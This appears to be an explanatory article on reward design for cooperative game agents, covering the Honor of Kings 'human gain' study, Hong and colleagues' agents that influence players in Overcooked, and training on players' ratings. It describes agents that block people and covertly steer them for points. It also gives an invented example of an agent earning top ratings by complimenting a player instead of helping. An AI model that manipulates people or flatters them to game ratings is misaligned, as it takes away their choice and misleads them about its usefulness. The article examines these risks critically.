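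FCP, MEP and HSP were each trained for 5 million time steps with the old reward and with the new one. Constructive interdependence rose steadily with the new reward and hardly changed with the old one. The task reward was about the same with both.

It is a little surprising that such a small bonus was enough. If a soup is worth 20 points and each handover counts as 1, passing all three onions adds only 0.9 points. Five such soups would add 4.5 points in the invented kitchen, but passing would need a bonus of 40 there to match carrying with a random partner. Agents also get the bonus only if the soup is delivered, so they have to make a successful handover by chance before they can learn from it. The agents in the experiment evidently did so often enough, or the rewards were on a different scale.

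The experiment doesn't test whether people like the retrained agents, because the agents never played with people. Some players might welcome help with the onions, while others who prefer to cook alone might be irritated by a counter full of them. To find out, researchers could let people play with both versions of FCP in Counter Circuit and then choose one as their partner for the next ten rounds.

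### Rewarding an agent for what the player gains

In Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues started with Wukong, an agent trained to win, and gave it extra reward when a simulated human teammate achieved the personal goals from their survey: a high MVP score, more highlights, more participation and more resources.

Simply adding the teammate's reward to the agent's own worked badly. The agent followed its teammate around for the whole match, and the team won far less often. Gao and colleagues explain that the agent was getting credit for things the teammate would have achieved anyway. They therefore calculated a "human gain":

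gain = what the player is expected to achieve after the agent's action − what the player would be expected to achieve with the original agent

Suppose Maya would earn 6 points towards her own goals with the original agent. If the new agent protects her and she earns 8, the gain is 2. If it follows her without helping and she still earns 6, the gain is 0, whereas a direct reward would count all 6. The method encourages only actions with a positive gain. The agent also keeps its original reward for winning.

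Fifteen players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% each played 20 matches, some with a team of four original agents and some with four retrained ones. They didn't know which agents they were playing with.

| | Top 1%, original | Top 1%, retrained | Top 30%, original | Top 30%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
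| Gaming experience | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Overall preference | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

*Ratings from 1 to 5, from Gao and colleagues.*

Players won slightly less often with the retrained agents but liked them much better. For gaming experience and overall preference, a rating of 3 meant "close to teaming up with human teammates". The weaker players rated the original agents below that level and the retrained agents well above it.

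The loss in performance is less certain than the gain in ratings. The percentages are consistent with about 150 matches per agent in each group, so few that differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But simulated matches also showed a small drop, and Gao and colleagues expected one. Players earned an extra $2 for a win, so a drop of about five percentage points would have cost them roughly nine cents a match.

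Part of the improvement may come from the agents' practice partners rather than from rewarding human gain. The original agents trained only with one another, while the retrained ones spent half their extra practice with a program that imitates people. A third version, with the same practice but rewarded only for winning, would show how much the new reward added. Players also read beforehand that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, which may have led them to judge the agents by that standard.

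In Overcooked, the same method could reward an agent for reducing the time a player spends waiting or backing up. The agent would earn a bonus only if the player lost less time than with an ordinary agent, so it wouldn't be rewarded just because the player was quick.

### Agents that steer people for points

An agent can also raise the team's score by changing what the player does. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents entirely on recordings of people cooking together. The method estimates which moves lead to more points later and can combine parts of different recordings into a plan that none of the recorded players carried out.

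Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* describes two tasks in which an agent played with people who didn't know about a scoring bonus. Soups counted double in one task if the person delivered them, and in the other if they were tomato soups. The agent learned to put a dish on the counter near the person and go for more ingredients. In one round, the person dropped an onion, picked up the dish and served the soup. The recordings contained no example of this strategy, only people putting down dishes and people picking up dishes that happened to be nearby. Teams with this agent averaged 220 points in the delivery task, about 50% more than teams with the next best agent, and 165 in the tomato task, about twice as much as the other teams.

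A second version also estimated the person's strategy from their recent moves. If the person seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent stood in the way. When the person turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

Hong and colleagues checked whether the agent was changing people's behaviour by pairing it with a program that always fetched onions. The agent's advantage over the other agents largely disappeared, which suggests that the advantage had depended on influencing people. Teams with people also earned more in the last 100 steps of a round than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the pots start empty and the first soup takes time.

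Only ten people took part, and the study measured points, not how people felt about being blocked. Other studies give some reason to expect that they minded. They could ignore the dish, but blocking took away a choice, and they couldn't know that being blocked was earning them points.

Micah Carroll, the first author of the 2019 Overcooked-AI paper, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a game but could be dangerous if an AI kept people away from other places or information. Carroll would accept an agent arguing for a strategy, "but not forcing me to do it if I don't want to". Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could steer people into doing worse, citing recommender systems that waste people's time as an example.

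Developers could subtract points whenever the agent stops a player from moving. This would discourage deliberate blocking but still allow the dish trick. Researchers would have to ask players whether they would accept that trick if they knew about it.

### What if agents trained on players' ratings?

Developers could learn from ratings what players object to, without anyone having to list it in advance. The usual method starts with an agent that can already do the task. People then rate its behaviour or choose between examples of it, a program turns their answers into a reward, and training continues with that reward. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest adding human feedback to GOAT's training in future work.

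Robotics researchers have trained robots with human feedback, mostly on a small scale. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 such studies. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and only one study measured trust. In their own virtual-reality experiment, people's feedback matched their sense of safety better when they chose when to give it than when the system asked for it. A cooking game could therefore let players press a button whenever the agent annoys them, though busy players might forget.

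Siu and colleagues suggest a reward that combines the score with measures that can be calculated without people, such as how often the agent makes moves that look like mistakes. In Hanabi, some of these measures predicted people's ratings, but only weakly or moderately, and Siu and colleagues doubt that one formula would suit every task. Such a reward might also discourage brilliant moves that look stupid at first, unless the agent could explain them in advance.

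A more basic problem with training on ratings is that the best-rated behaviour may not be the most helpful. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) proves that if another agent can influence a collaborator's actions, training that collaborator on preferences generally doesn't produce the best one for the task. This is because preferences don't necessarily reflect which interventions lead to success.

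In the invented ratings from earlier, each soup adds 0.6 points and often being in the way subtracts 1. Suppose the agent can also send compliments, which add 0.8.

| Agent | Soups | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its ground | 5 | 4.6 |
| Gives way | 4 | 5.0 |
| Stands in a corner and compliments Maya | 3 | 5.2 |

*Invented ratings on a seven-point scale.*

Training on these ratings would favour the agent that stays in the corner and leaves Maya to make all three soups herself. She never sees the soups that don't get made. Giving way to her is different from flattering her, because she may truly prefer making four soups in peace to making five with constant interruptions.

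One safeguard is to have the agent try to please the player only when doing so is unlikely to jeopardize the task. Gao and colleagues tested an agent that pursued its teammate's goals only while it estimated the team's chance of winning to be above a set level. Raising that level led to more wins but less help with the teammate's goals. In a cooking game, an agent could give way to the player while the soup is cooking, but not when a finished soup is waiting.

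Researchers could also check whether people overestimate how much a popular agent helps. After a few rounds with each agent, players would see the average score other people got with it, then choose one agent for the next ten rounds at a fixed rate of pay. If they still chose the agent that gives way, they would be knowingly accepting less soup for a more pleasant partner. If they dropped the agent in the corner after seeing its score, its high ratings would have depended on players not knowing how little it helped.
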